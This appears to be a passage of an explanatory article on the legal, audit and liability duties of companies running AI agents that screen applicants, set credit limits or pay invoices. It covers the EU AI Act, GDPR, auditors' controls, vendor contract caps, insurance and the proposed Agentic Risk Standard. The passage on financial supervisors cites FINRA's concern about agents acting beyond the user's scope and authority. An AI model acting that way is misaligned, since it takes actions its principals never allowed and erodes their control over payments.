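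The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. A company that uses an AI system for these purposes must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The company must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. By default, Copilot Studio keeps transcripts for only 30 days. An amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

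Makers should also check whether the Act treats their company as the system's provider. A provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A business that builds a hiring agent in Copilot Studio may therefore have to meet a provider's heavier duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, and can't assume that the platform vendor has met them.

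| Agent | GDPR Article 22 | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches supplier invoices | Rarely applies | No |
| Sets credit limits for companies | Generally doesn't apply, because it protects individuals | Generally no |
| Sets credit limits for consumers | Applies if nobody is meaningfully involved | Yes |
| Rejects job applicants | Applies if nobody is meaningfully involved | Yes |

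The invoice agent mostly falls outside these rules because its suppliers are companies and a delayed payment is seldom a significant decision about a person. Freelancers are an exception because the rules could apply to them. Holding a freelancer's invoice for two days to check the price is unlikely to be a significant decision, but stopping all work with that freelancer might well be one. The rest of the GDPR still applies, since invoices and emails contain people's names and contact details.

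A credit-limit agent can look almost identical on the platform. A new order arrives, the agent reads the customer's payment history, and a workflow raises or lowers the limit. If the customers are consumers, the company needs legal advice before it turns on the trigger. If they include both companies and sole traders, a fixed rule could send every sole trader's case to a person, because a sole trader is an individual as well as a business.

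US rules vary by state. AI for FIs (2026), a newsletter for financial institutions, reports that a Colorado law will require notice of certain automated decisions from January 1, 2027, and a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome. A company with customers in Colorado should check the statute itself to see which decisions it covers. To explain an adverse decision made by an agent, the company will need a complete record of that agent's run.

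### What auditors need from an agent that posts entries

An agent that creates entries in the accounts becomes part of the company's financial-reporting controls, the checks that keep significant errors out of the published figures. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of listed companies to assess these controls every year. A private company may have no such duty, but its auditor will still want to know how payments originate.

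The company needs evidence that each control operated, not just a description of the control. An auditor might pick 25 payments above $1,000 and ask for the approval behind each one, with the approver's name, the time and the documents the approver was shown. If one approval is missing, the company can't show that the control worked for that payment, even if the amount was right.

Fixed rules are easier to audit than a model's decisions. If the accounting system rejects every unapproved proposal above $1,000, an auditor can test the rule once or twice and then check that nobody has changed it. That isn't enough for a model's decision, so the company should avoid naming the model's judgement as the control. In the invoice process, the model reads the total, and the controls are the comparison with the purchase order and the manager's approval.

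In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) recommend the same separation for payment systems in general. They put the agent's planning in one layer, authorisation in a second and settlement (the actual transfer of money) in a third, and keep the last two under fixed rules. They see the main danger as a system that can make irreversible payments without proper controls, rather than the use of probabilities itself. They present the layers as a way of thinking about design, not as a tested standard. They also note that people still choose the rules, so a fixed limit can be reliably enforced and still be too high.

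To check separation of duties, the auditor will compare the list of people who can change the agent, its workflow or its permissions with the list of people who can approve its payments. No one should be on both lists. Platform administrators belong on the first, but companies often forget them because administrators rarely edit an agent.

Change control means that nobody alters a live process without a test and another person's approval. For every version of the instructions, the company should be able to show who asked for the change, what the tests found, who approved it and when it went live. The rewording that led to the 17 double payments had no test results and no second approver. An auditor who compared the list of versions with the list of approvals would have found the gap even if no supplier had complained. The vendor's changes to the model are harder to control because the company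 doesn't approve them. The company's weekly run of 20 known cases at least provides dated evidence that the agent still behaved as expected.

Auditors judge a weak control by the loss it could have allowed as well as the actual loss. The double payments came to $8,800, but with a daily limit of $70,000 for unapproved drafts, a worse instruction could have produced up to $210,000 of wrong payments in the same three days. A lower daily limit therefore reduces both the possible loss and the seriousness of the weakness.

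Financial supervisors have only begun to address agents. AI for FIs reports that US bank supervisors updated their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI from it. The exclusion doesn't remove a bank's general duties to control payments and keep proper accounts. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, was more specific in December 2025. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that FINRA told firms to develop procedures against hallucinations (plausible but false output) and to watch for agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Neither document applies to an ordinary company's accounts department, but a reviewer there could use FINRA's concern about scope to test an agent's permissions.

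### Who bears the loss

If a company's agent misleads a customer, the customer may have a claim against the company, as happened with Air Canada. If the agent causes the company itself a loss, there may be nobody else to pay. Lichtenberg writes in Fortune that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses money, which is too sweeping as a general claim but closer to the truth in the second case.

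The platform vendor is the obvious party to claim against, and UNCITRAL's model law doesn't affect such a claim. The contract usually determines how much can be recovered. Business software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. At about $500 a month in credits, such a cap would limit the invoice company to $6,000, less than the $8,800 it paid twice. It would probably recover nothing anyway, because the fault was in its own instruction. A consultant who built the agent might owe more if the contract made the consultant responsible for testing.

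Contracts with suppliers and customers can prevent some disputes. The company could agree with its suppliers that an email from the agent never changes a price, and that either side will return a duplicate payment within 14 days. Standard wording for such agreements is still in development. *Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) was written for the European Law Institute, but the May 28 version was a working draft that the institute had not approved.

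Insurance may not cover the gap. Cyber policies typically respond to attacks and crime policies to theft or fraud, and the reminder payments involved neither, because an authorised agent paid real suppliers through the normal system. The company should describe that exact case to its insurer and ask for a written answer on whether it is covered, whether the policy excludes losses from generative AI, and whether cover depends on controls such as human approval above a certain amount.

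In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and the companies Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs proposed a different form of protection in *Quantifying Trust*. Their Agentic Risk Standard treats each task as a job with a signed agreement and fixed stages. For a job like writing a report, a neutral account holds the fee until someone has verified the work. If the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can judge the result, as in currency trading, an underwriter can assess the risk, charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer. The agent's provider may also have to deposit collateral before it can access the money. The customer can choose to go ahead without the underwriter.

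Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research told Lichtenberg that this makes the user's protection "deterministic, not probabilistic". The claim holds only if the underwriter can pay and everyone accepts the finding that the agent failed. So far, the researchers have tested the scheme in a simplified simulation. The scheme substantially reduced users' losses there, but with trade-offs between protecting users, keeping the underwriter solvent and limiting the burden on businesses that offer agents. They say work remains on measuring real failure rates, errors in detecting failures and attempts to exploit the scheme.

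The researchers acknowledge that pricing is the hardest part. If a company would recover half of a $1,000 invoice paid in error, the expected loss per invoice is $5 at an error rate of 1% and 50 cents at 0.1%. A test of 300 invoices that finds no errors is compatible with both rates, so an underwriter with only that evidence could set the premium ten times too high or too low. Errors also occur together, because one reworded instruction can affect every customer who copied it, and one model update can affect thousands of agents on the same day. An underwriter with too little capital would fail under so many simultaneous claims.

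The proposal suits a customer who hires someone else's agent better than a company that runs its own. The invoice company would be both the agent's provider and its customer, so any collateral it deposited would only compensate itself. An outside underwriter could still take on part of the risk, but would probably ask for the same information as the auditor, starting with the error rate and the approval records. Without such cover, the company should set the agent's daily limit no higher than a loss it can afford.
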